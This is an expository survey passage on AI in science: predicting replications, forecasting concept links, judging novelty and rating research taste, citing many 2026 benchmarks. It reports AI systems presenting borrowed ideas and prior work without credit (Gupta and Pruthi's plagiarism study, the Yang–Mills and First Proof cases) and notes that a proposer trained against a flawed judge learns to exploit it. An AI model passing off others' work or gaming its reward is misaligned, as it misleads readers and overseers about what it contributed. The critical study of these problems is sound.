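A finding replicates if a new study of the same question, with new data, gives a similar result. Simple statistics already predict this to some extent. Let z be the original effect divided by its standard error. If nothing biased the original estimate, and nobody had prior reason to expect a particular effect size, a repeat of the same size will be significant in the same direction with probability

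Φ((z − 1.96)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A result with p = 0.05 has z = 1.96 and a 50% chance of success. One with p = 0.001 has z = 3.29 and a chance of 83%. A larger repeat study raises these figures, and selective publication lowers them.

Prediction markets, where researchers bet on replications, do no better than a more refined version of this calculation. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares the two on 70 studies and finds Brier scores of 0.216 for the statistical method and 0.220 for the markets. Both are only somewhat better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and the markets were too optimistic. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models that correctly predicted 71% of a new set of replications, similar to markets (*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*).

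The largest comparison of people and machines is SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 social-science papers replicated. Human forecasts were right 76% of the time when collected through a structured group discussion and 78% of the time when collected through a market. None of the three automated systems was consistently effective.

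The reference answer for whether a study replicated is debatable, because it depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applies 13 definitions of success to the replications, and the success rate ranges from 28.6% to 74.8%.

In 2025 the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, opened the problem to outside teams with any automated method. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives the outcome of all three rounds:

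| Round | Claims scored | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Teams in the second round could train on the results of the first. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Since 55% of the second round's claims replicated, a rule that always predicted success would have scored 55%. The median team was therefore about a third of the way from that rule's score to that of SCORE's human forecasters. The third round used claims about health behaviour, of which only 46% replicated, and the most confident forecasts were much too optimistic.

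In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the predicted chance of replication centred on nearly 60% for claims that replicated and about 50% for claims that didn't. Even in the best round, then, the forecasts did not mark the typical failure as likely to fail.

A more unusual approach is to have language models simulate the original study's participants. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. Labeling every study replicable would score 78%, if F1 is calculated with replicable studies as the positive class.

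### New links between concepts

A forecaster can also predict which topics researchers will combine next. The usual method represents the literature as a network in which each concept is a node and two concepts are linked if a paper mentions both. The forecaster then ranks the unlinked pairs by how likely a future paper is to connect them.

Suppose five papers on plants create these links: wind–stem thickness, wind–ethylene (a plant hormone), touch–stem thickness, touch–ethylene and touch–calcium. The simplest forecast counts the neighbours that each unlinked pair shares:

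| Unlinked pair | Shared neighbours | Count |
|---|---|---|
| wind–touch | stem thickness, ethylene | 2 |
| stem thickness–ethylene | wind, touch | 2 |
| stem thickness–calcium | touch | 1 |
| ethylene–calcium | touch | 1 |
| wind–calcium | none | 0 |

The method favours a paper on wind and touch, which is a sensible guess. But if the breakthrough is that wind changes calcium levels in the stem, the method ranks it last.

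Science4Cast, a competition built on AI papers, made this kind of forecasting popular. Its strongest entries relied on hand-picked features of the network, such as shared neighbours, and beat systems that learned their own features. Gu and Krenn later tried to predict which new combinations would have a high impact.

New links between concepts are rare, so even an accurate method of predicting them produces mostly false alarms. If researchers connect 500 of the almost 500,000 pairs in a network of 1,000 concepts, a method that catches 90% of those links and wrongly flags 10% of the remaining pairs will produce 450 correct forecasts and nearly 50,000 wrong ones. A correct forecast shows only that two terms appeared in the same paper, and that paper may report that the two are unrelated.

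### Does good prediction show understanding?

Tu and colleagues call reliable prediction a central test of whether we understand the processes behind a result. Their example is Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict the density of gallium years before anyone isolated it. The argument is that a forecaster can't recall the result of a new experiment, so one who keeps predicting such results correctly must understand what produces them.

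However, a model can also find the answer from regularities in the literature. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small models from scratch on 20 years of neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order. These models did as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text, and the largest beat the human experts. Success on BrainBench therefore doesn't require reading as humans do. But reversed text contains the same information as the original, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models had learned something about the brain or only about how neuroscientists write.

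A more telling test is a case where the usual pattern and the actual mechanism give different answers, and the battery liquids may be one. An agent that understood them should not rank conductivity almost perfectly and then do worse than chance on the voltage they withstand. Tu and colleagues found that agents often calculated a quantity that was easy to simulate but didn't determine the result. A rule of thumb can produce these mixed results because it can work for one property and fail for another.

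Poor prediction doesn't prove ignorance either. The specialists in Sehwag and colleagues' test were no more accurate than the models, but they knew which results theory could settle and which needed an experiment. In economics, newer models show some ability to tell which results are hard to predict. GPT-6 Astra and the other models in Vivalt's study gave 80% ranges that contained the real effect about 80% of the time, and they gave wider ranges for the effects that proved harder to predict.

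## Recognising what is new

A forecast that researchers will soon link two concepts is useful only if nobody has linked them already. Referees, funders and authors also have to determine whether anyone has already done a piece of work before they call it new.

### Novelty, originality and significance

A study can have any one of these qualities without the other two:

- **Novelty** means that nobody has done the work before. If the biologist copies a published wind experiment step by step but paints the fan purple, the study is probably novel. The design still comes from someone else, and nobody needs the result.
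- **Originality** means that the author didn't take the idea from a source. A student who notices, without having read about it, that wind makes plants stouter has had an original idea. Botanists published it long ago, so it isn't novel, and a paper on it would add nothing.
- **Significance** means that the work is worth doing. Suppose growers set their fans by a single small study. Repeating it with the same protocol would be neither novel nor original, but it could save them years of wasted electricity.

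Schopf and Färber note in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) that researchers often use "novelty" and "originality" interchangeably. The difference matters for language models because a model that trained on a paper may reproduce its idea with no record of the source, whereas a biologist can usually name the paper an idea came from. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) has separate chapters for known results that GPT-5 rediscovered, connections it found in the literature, and new results.

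### Why novelty depends on the search

One earlier paper proves that an idea is old, but no search proves that it is new, because the earlier paper may be somewhere nobody looked. If *q* is the chance that earlier work exists, and *s* is the chance that a search would find it, the chance that it exists after a search finds nothing is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Suppose *q*, the chance before searching that an idea is old, is 50%. A search then finds no earlier paper containing the idea. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a paper, the chance that the idea is old falls to 9%. If it had only a 30% chance, the chance that the idea is old is still 41%. Two equally good judges can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same idea is new because one searched harder.

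### Ideas that experts rated as novel

The best-known evidence that models produce novel ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 specialists in language technology to write one research idea each within ten days, and had an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. The agent retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates (which left about 5%) and picked the best in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

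A model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and in a small check, experts could not tell the AI ideas from the human ones. In 298 blind reviews by 79 experts, the AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty. The design controls well for differences in topic and writing style. But the agent selected its submissions from about 200 distinct ideas per topic, while each person submitted one idea, and some may have held back their best.

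In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas and reviewers scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in score, on a ten-point scale:

| Criterion | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

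Carrying out an idea can't change whether somebody had it before, so the one-point fall in novelty scores suggests either that the first ratings were too high or that disappointing results led reviewers to rate everything lower. Novelty also fell less than the other scores. The follow-up therefore supports the claim that the AI ideas worked less well than expected more strongly than the claim that they were old.

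### Borrowed ideas

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' software, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. Luo and colleagues tested a later version of The AI Scientist for hidden pitfalls.

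A document counted as plagiarised if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, or if much of it combined two or three earlier works without credit. The source papers' authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The total was 18 (36%) including cases where those authors could not be reached. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

Five of the 14 published examples were confirmed cases (36%), compared with seven of the 36 new proposals (19%). With numbers this small, the difference may be due to chance, but people who pick out impressive examples may also favour ideas that have already worked for someone else.

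Gupta and Pruthi's findings may explain the high novelty ratings, since a reviewer who doesn't know the source of a borrowed idea, and has no reason to look for one, will probably think the idea is new. Their study doesn't show that models borrow more than people do, because it did not include human proposals.

### The Erdős announcement

In October 2025, a model found old work and people announced it as new. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI.

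eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

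GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, and Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate. Weil mistakenly claimed that nobody had solved the problems, when the solutions were only missing from one person's list. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own, which blames the model for Weil's mistake.

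### How automated novelty checks work

Systems that generate research ideas often include a novelty check. Gupta and Pruthi describe the one in Si and colleagues' software:

1. **Retrieve.** A model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of papers, and refines them until it has 100 papers or has searched ten times.
2. **Compare.** The model rates the papers for relevance and compares the idea with each of the ten closest.
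3. **Decide.** If the model judges any of the ten to be substantially similar, it discards the idea.

This check removed only about 1% of proposals. If 19% of the remaining proposals were borrowed, the same share as among the 36 new ones, the check caught at most about one borrowed proposal in 20. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and came from the top of the software's ranking.

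Retrieval can miss earlier work that uses different words. For example, a search for "wind" and "thick stems" can miss papers on thigmomorphogenesis, the botanists' term for how touch and wind change a plant's growth. Newer models should do better, since GPT-5 could match concepts between fields that use different terms, but they will still miss unpublished work if they search only published papers.

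A paper missed in retrieval can only make an idea look newer than it is. The comparison step can fail to notice that an idea was assembled from three papers, because the model compares the idea with one paper at a time and none of the three closely resembles it. The decision step is difficult because similarity has no natural cut-off. If each of these three steps works 80% of the time on borrowed ideas, the whole check catches only about half of them (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

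### Scores bunched in the middle

RINoBench, Schopf and Färber's benchmark of novelty judgments, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023. Each idea comes with about 25 related papers from the source paper's reference list, so the model does not have to search for them. The model scores the idea from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), and the reference answer comes from the conference reviewers' ratings.

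Schopf and Färber report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five ratings, and the average error in points. The number of test ideas with each rating makes it possible to add two simple rules for comparison:

| Judge | Macro F1 (higher is better) | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Random guesses, with each rating as common as in the test | about 20 | 1.20 |
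| Always answering 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |

GPT-5 had the highest macro F1 of the seven models, but random guessing would score higher. Always answering 3 would give a smaller average error than any of the models. The models might still be able to recognise novelty, because a model that ranked the ideas well but scored them all too high would also do badly on both measures.

The reference answers also have problems. The reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together, so an idea that was new but trivial could get a low score. Schopf and Färber also dropped the 45% of submissions whose ratings differed by more than one point, which makes experts look more consistent than they are.

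Models newer than GPT-5 have the same weakness. *Think-Probe-Respond* (August 2026) reports a best macro F1 of 17.1 on RINoBench, and the models still gave mostly 3s and 4s. Gemini 3 Pro occasionally gave a 1 or a 5, while the other models were almost never right when the correct score was 1 or 5. In *NovBench* (2026), models wrote novelty assessments for 1,684 papers from a language-technology conference, and the assessments also showed a limited understanding of novelty.

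### New work marked down

Models that avoid extreme scores misjudge both the least and the most novel ideas. On RINoBench, no model identified any of the 15 test ideas that weren't novel at all. GPT-5 and the three other reasoning models also failed to identify any of the 34 most novel ones. An editor using such scores would see little difference between a repeat of old work and a new line of research.

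AI reviewers may also give novelty too little weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a study by Shin and colleagues, who found that AI-written reviews focus on technical validity and neglect novelty compared with expert reviews. That would hurt unusual papers most, because an early attempt at something new tends to have more technical faults than another refinement of a standard method.

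A reviewer could also wrongly dismiss new work by citing an earlier paper that doesn't exist or doesn't contain the result. When Schopf and Färber supplied the related papers, only 4.2% of the smallest model's claims about earlier work lacked support in those papers, and at most 1.3% of any other model's. Models may do worse from memory. ChatGPT, asked to prove a theorem, wrongly attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth. A reviewer who made that mistake would dismiss a new theorem as already known, but how often AI reviewers do this is unclear.

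### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

A result can be new and correct and still depend on earlier work more than its author acknowledges. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. Five outside experts examined it and issued a statement in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the announced result. The experts wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

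A proof checker can't detect missing credit because it checks only whether each step follows logically. The result is still new, since nobody had proved it before, but a reader who sees no citations will overestimate how much of the argument OpenAI's system contributed.

Smaller results have the same problem. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on First Proof's June round, describes AI solutions that reused earlier methods, and in places copied papers word for word, without citing them. By October, First Proof (2026) was grading attribution separately from correctness. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of those from ProofCouncil, which used Astra as a base model. ProofCouncil's extra software evidently helped, so attribution can improve without a better model.

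Unpublished work is harder to credit. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid motion, led to a dispute with the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked privately on related equations for about a year. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), OpenAI began work on September 1 after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved.

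Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed directions from the pair's unpublished work, and OpenAI denied it. Smithsonian Magazine quotes OpenAI's statement that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool, Codex, could not have influenced the system. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI later credited the pair with concurrent work and offered to recognise their priority. Even if no details leaked, the rumour was useful because it suggested which problems were worth a large amount of computing. Buckmaster credits much of the pair's success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

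### When a recombination is new

*Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) opens with a saying that an idea is just "a new combination of old elements". If so, a proposal can be new even if its parts are old. Most of the human experts' submissions in TasteVal were combinations of this kind.

The studies above treat such combinations differently. A new combination of known approaches earns a 3, or "somewhat novel", on Schopf and Färber's scale. A proposal that mixes two or three earlier works without credit earns a 4 out of 5 for plagiarism on Gupta and Pruthi's scale. The same proposal could receive both scores, because a combination can be novel even if its parts aren't original. Citing the earlier works would remove the plagiarism without changing the novelty.

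How much credit the combination deserves depends on what it adds. Suppose one paper reports on tomato seedlings given ten minutes of wind a day, and another on seedlings given extra calcium. A study that combines the treatments and finds that their effects add up is new but predictable. If it found that calcium worked only in wind, that would be something neither paper contained.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can try all known methods and also keep going for longer "in more treacherous waters". The counterexample required a tedious construction that few people would have attempted without a sign that it would work. Several experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically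 richer, but that is a judgment about the counterexample's significance and does not make it less new.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a stricter standard for human authors. It subtracts everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and gives credit for what remains, such as the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. A routine recombination would get almost no credit. However, the standard measures a person's contribution, not whether the result is new. It would also rise as the tools improve, so a proof that gets credit one year might not get any a year later.

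## Choosing problems that matter

A question can be new and still be a waste of time, as with the purple fan. Most tests of research taste don't test the choice of question. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, for example, supplies the problem.

### Three meanings of taste

Testers who do study the choice of problem define good taste in different ways:

- **Agreement:** preferring the same ideas as experienced researchers.
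- **Impact:** picking out the work that others will later build on.
- **Value in its own right:** picking questions whose answers would teach people something important, whether or not anyone notices.

Important work can go unrecognised for decades, as Gregor Mendel's paper on peas did. In 1866 Mendel reported that traits such as seed colour pass from parent to offspring in separate units, which became the basis of genetics. Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist who corresponded with Mendel, didn't see its importance. Few people cited the paper until other botanists rediscovered the results in 1900.

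Suppose a tester in 1870 had asked a judge to choose between Mendel's paper and a fashionable botany paper from the same year. If botanists had supplied the reference answer, a judge who chose Mendel's paper would probably have been marked wrong. If the tester had counted citations, Mendel's paper would have lost after ten years but won after fifty. If the tester had scored the papers on their value in its own right, Mendel's would have won immediately, but the tester would have had no way of knowing that it should. In practice, testers who want to measure value ask experts to judge it, so they again measure agreement with experts.

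### Agreement about safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as researchers who study how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the others. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

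The raw scores were nearly useless as reference answers. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers outside that discussion, and broke down the results by how confident the researcher was:

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
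| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing at random would give 50%. Discussion helped only in the 65 of 353 post-discussion comparisons where a researcher ended up strongly confident.

Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores matched the labels an estimated 77% of the time, and 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

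The 77% therefore measures how often experts agree on choices that at least one expert found easy, not how often they agree about research proposals in general. The filter also makes a low score stronger evidence against a model, because the score can't be attributed to pairs that divided the experts.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. This is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would typically score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time, so luck may not fully explain the result.

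Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but their explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, so part of the failure came from this focus and can be reduced by changing the prompt.

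Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The lowest-scoring model got about 41%. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% could be bad luck, or the model could have reliably favoured a quality that the researchers didn't value.

Agreement tests can also reward the wrong skill. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often just noted which techniques particular researchers liked. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had eight models choose between the next step a paper's authors recommended and one taken from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' direction in both orders of presentation for 45% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. But a program that picked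 the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have scored 80%. In a small pilot, people chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, so the authors' plans may not be a very good standard either.

### Better designs for weaker questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separated the value of a question from the quality of the study design. Their test, SnyderBench, uses the work of James Snyder, a leading political scientist who was Hall's adviser. They gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 Snyder papers as examples of good taste. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

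Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and, assuming nobody yet knew the answers, which proposal would teach people more about an important question.

GPT-4's designs beat those in Snyder's papers only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states differ in many other ways. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's designs more often than not, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which circumstances assign a policy almost at random. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could draw on methods that political scientists have refined since. The models' proposals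 could also assume that suitable data would be available, while Snyder's designs had to work on real data.

The models' questions were mostly rated less valuable than those in Snyder's highly cited papers. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because Snyder's papers were the successes of a long career, while the models' proposals were not the best of a larger set. Hall and Myers also found that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, and they suspect that models may have no clear target.

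However, if the graders had no shared standard at all, the models should have won about half of the comparisons. Suppose each grader prefers Snyder's question in a random 65% of pairs, chosen independently of the other graders. The models then lose clearly, although two graders agree on only 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 55% of pairs. Graders can therefore share a mild preference for Snyder's questions while agreeing on particular pairs barely more often than chance. That preference may also have come mainly from the AI graders.

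### Training a judge on citations

The later impact of research provides far more data for testing a model's taste than expert opinion does. *TastyBench*, an early attempt from 2025, tested whether models could predict how quickly papers collect citations. Leading models did this badly, and the researchers suspected that citation rate was a flawed measure of taste.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, went further and trained models on citations. They define a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations over an unlimited future:

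I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t. A model has good taste if it can tell which of two papers has the higher total and can propose ideas with high totals. The training has three steps:

1. **Collect pairs.** From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, Tong and colleagues made about 720,000 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other.
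2. **Train a judge.** A model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise.
3. **Train a proposer.** Another model reads a paper and writes several ideas for follow-up work. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

Both papers in a pair came from the same field and year, so the judge couldn't succeed just by favouring older papers or larger fields. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper whichever paper came first. Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on unfamiliar fields and other measures of a paper's reception.

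The training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained judge also scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, so at least some of what it had learned still held for new papers.

The evidence for the proposer is weaker. An ensemble of judges preferred its ideas to the untrained model's, but the evaluation did not measure actual citations. Training against an imperfect judge also teaches a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge has learned to predict more citations for titles with a fashionable term, the proposer is rewarded for using one.

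The definition counts citations indefinitely, so Mendel's paper would score well under it. The paper would score badly in training, because the labels count only the citations received so far, and the newest training papers had only a year or two to receive them. Training on a great but neglected paper would therefore teach the judge to reject similar work.

### What researchers did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole research communities. They had agents running six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and computing research. They then compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers that people published between January and August 2026. This comparison covers whole research plans, whereas forecasts of new links between concepts require only that two terms appear together.

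One score measures how much the proposals and the human papers cite the same literature. The other breaks each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. It measures how many parts of the human papers also appear in similar proposals, giving more weight to rare matches. A part has a weight of 1 if half of the human papers share it with a similar paper, and 4 if only a sixteenth do.

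Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another to establish a human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level for ideas was only 11% to 14% of the maximum, so the agents typically reached about 2% of the maximum. Using up to 17 times as many proposals didn't bring them close to the human level.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. A researcher who published in August 2026 could respond to a paper or a new model from that January, while the agents' literature ended in 2025. Proposals that people wrote in December 2025 would be a fairer standard. However, models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than newer models that might have seen the 2026 papers, so extra knowledge didn't obviously help.

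The agents matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. This seems to contradict SnyderBench, where models were better at design than at choosing questions. But IdeaTaste measures resemblance to human papers, so an agent gets no credit for finding a better approach than the community's. The fields also differ, since a political scientist can often apply a known kind of natural experiment, while a machine-learning paper usually needs a new method.

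Zhong and colleagues anticipated that some unmatched proposals might be neglected opportunities, and had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing their source. AI proposals trailed human papers most on expected success, and the unmatched ones did worst, so most unmatched proposals are probably weaker rather than ahead of their time. But a low average can't rule out an important idea among 90,000 proposals, and experts can overlook one, as the botanist Carl Nägeli did when he failed to see the importance of Mendel's work.

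### Popularity or importance

Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect the author's visibility, the journal's prestige and networks of colleagues more than the quality of the research. Citations gained by luck can also attract more citations. Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each, and every later author cites one of them with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. In the long run, every split of the citations is equally likely, so there is a two-in-three chance that one of the two papers ends up with at least twice as many as the other.

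That kind of luck doesn't show in an abstract, so a judge that is right 83% of the time must be detecting something that was there at the start. It could be importance, but it could equally be a fashionable topic. Matching papers by field and year doesn't distinguish the two, because some topics within a field are more fashionable than others.

Tong and colleagues reply that a community's verdict reflects more than fashion. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They treat citations as such a verdict because researchers reuse and extend work they find valuable. Zhong and colleagues similarly value published papers as a record of the directions researchers actually chose.

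Hume's argument only partly supports using citations to measure importance. He wanted experienced, unprejudiced judges, and he gave great weight to works that people still admire after centuries. A citation count includes citations from anyone who writes a paper, and many authors cite a work because others did. Mendel's paper passes Hume's test of time, but its citation count would have made it look unimportant for more than 30 years. Citations over decades are much better evidence of importance than citations over two years, but developers who want to train a model now can't wait for them.

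### Could a model ever choose better questions?

Hall and Myers raise the possibility that a good research question is a "relational good", a term they take from Alex Imas for something people value because a human made it. They don't claim to know whether this is so. If it is, one can argue that models will never surpass people at choosing questions:

1. The value of a research question comes at least partly from a human community that cares about it.
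2. The community gives more of this value to questions that people ask.
3. If a community decides what is valuable, a model can at best match its judgment.

The first premise is plausible for some questions. Whether a study of voter turnout matters depends on what people want from a democracy. But a cheaper way to thicken stems could lower a tomato grower's electricity bill, which would be useful even if every biologist thought the method dull.

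The grading results also give the premise little support. If a community gives questions their value, its members should largely agree about which ones are valuable, and the graders in SnyderBench didn't. Their disagreement doesn't show that questions have no objective value, either. From recordings of the discussions in TASTE, Baig and colleagues attributed only 21% of disagreements to different views about importance, tractability and novelty. Another 23% came from different predictions that experiments could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. Misreadings, confusing text, ambiguity about the question and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 37%. The proportions may differ in political science, but experts who agree about what makes a proposal valuable can still disagree about the value of a particular one.

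The second premise can't explain why models lost on SnyderBench, because the graders didn't know who had written each proposal. It may still matter outside the test, where researchers might ignore a good question once they learn that it came from a model. That would limit the question's influence, but the answer would be just as informative.

The third premise does not distinguish judging questions from proposing them. If the community's verdict is the reference answer, no judge can score above 100%, but a model could still propose questions that the community values more than any its own members thought of. A model could also predict the community's eventual verdict better than any single member, since individual researchers often disagree with that verdict. The argument therefore doesn't establish a limit on models, even if its first premise is true.

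### What a better test would need

A better test would have people and models propose questions on the same day, from the same literature. Independent researchers would then design a study for each question, so that a proposer's skill at design couldn't make up for a dull question. They would run a random selection of the studies, including ones on questions the experts disliked. Otherwise, questions that experts undervalue, as they did Mendel's work, would never be studied, and the test would again measure what experts already believe.

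Researchers shouldn't know who proposed the questions they work on. Before the work starts, the testers should decide what counts as success, such as whether growers change how they run their fans or whether specialists abandon a belief. They should check again after ten or twenty years, because some important results take that long to matter.

If a judge picks the better of two questions 60% of the time, a tester needs about 194 independent pairs, or 388 completed studies, to have an 80% chance of showing that the judge isn't guessing. If each study took two months, as the tomato study did, that would be about 65 years of work. AI research is the most likely place to start, because agents can already run many of its experiments. But a good question could still look bad if an agent carried out the study poorly.

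An easier but partial test for the Mendel problem would be to train a model only on text from before 1900 and check whether it picks out papers that readers of the time ignored. A current model wouldn't work because its training data includes the fact that Mendel was right.

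## What reliance on AI does to scientists' understanding and diversity

An AI model could harm biology by suggesting the same research question to a thousand biologists, even if the question is good. It could also lead each of them to overestimate how much they understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that these two dangers are connected. They warn that scientists could produce more while understanding less, though they don't oppose all use of AI in research.

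### Three illusions

Messeri and Crockett describe three false beliefs that scientists may form when they rely on AI. Suppose the tomato biologist has a program that predicts stem thickness from photographs of seedlings:

- The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. The predictions are accurate, so the biologist feels able to explain stem growth, but the program may only be recognising the pots on the windy bench.
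- The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one has considered every testable hypothesis, when one has considered only those that AI tools can test. The biologist compares 500 treatments by photograph and never asks about hormones inside the stem, which a camera can't show.
- The illusion of objectivity is the belief that a tool has no standpoint, or that it represents every standpoint. A standpoint is a perspective that comes from someone's social position, training or experience. If commercial growers labelled the training photographs, "healthy" may mean "easy to sell", which matters little to a gardener on a windy hillside.

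In a scientific or epistemic monoculture, one set of methods, questions or viewpoints dominates the alternatives. The metaphor comes from farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but lets one disease destroy the whole field. Messeri and Crockett distinguish a monoculture of knowing, in which most researchers use the same methods and ask the questions that suit those methods, from a monoculture of knowers, in which most research reflects the same standpoint.

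### The argument step by step

Their argument has roughly seven premises:

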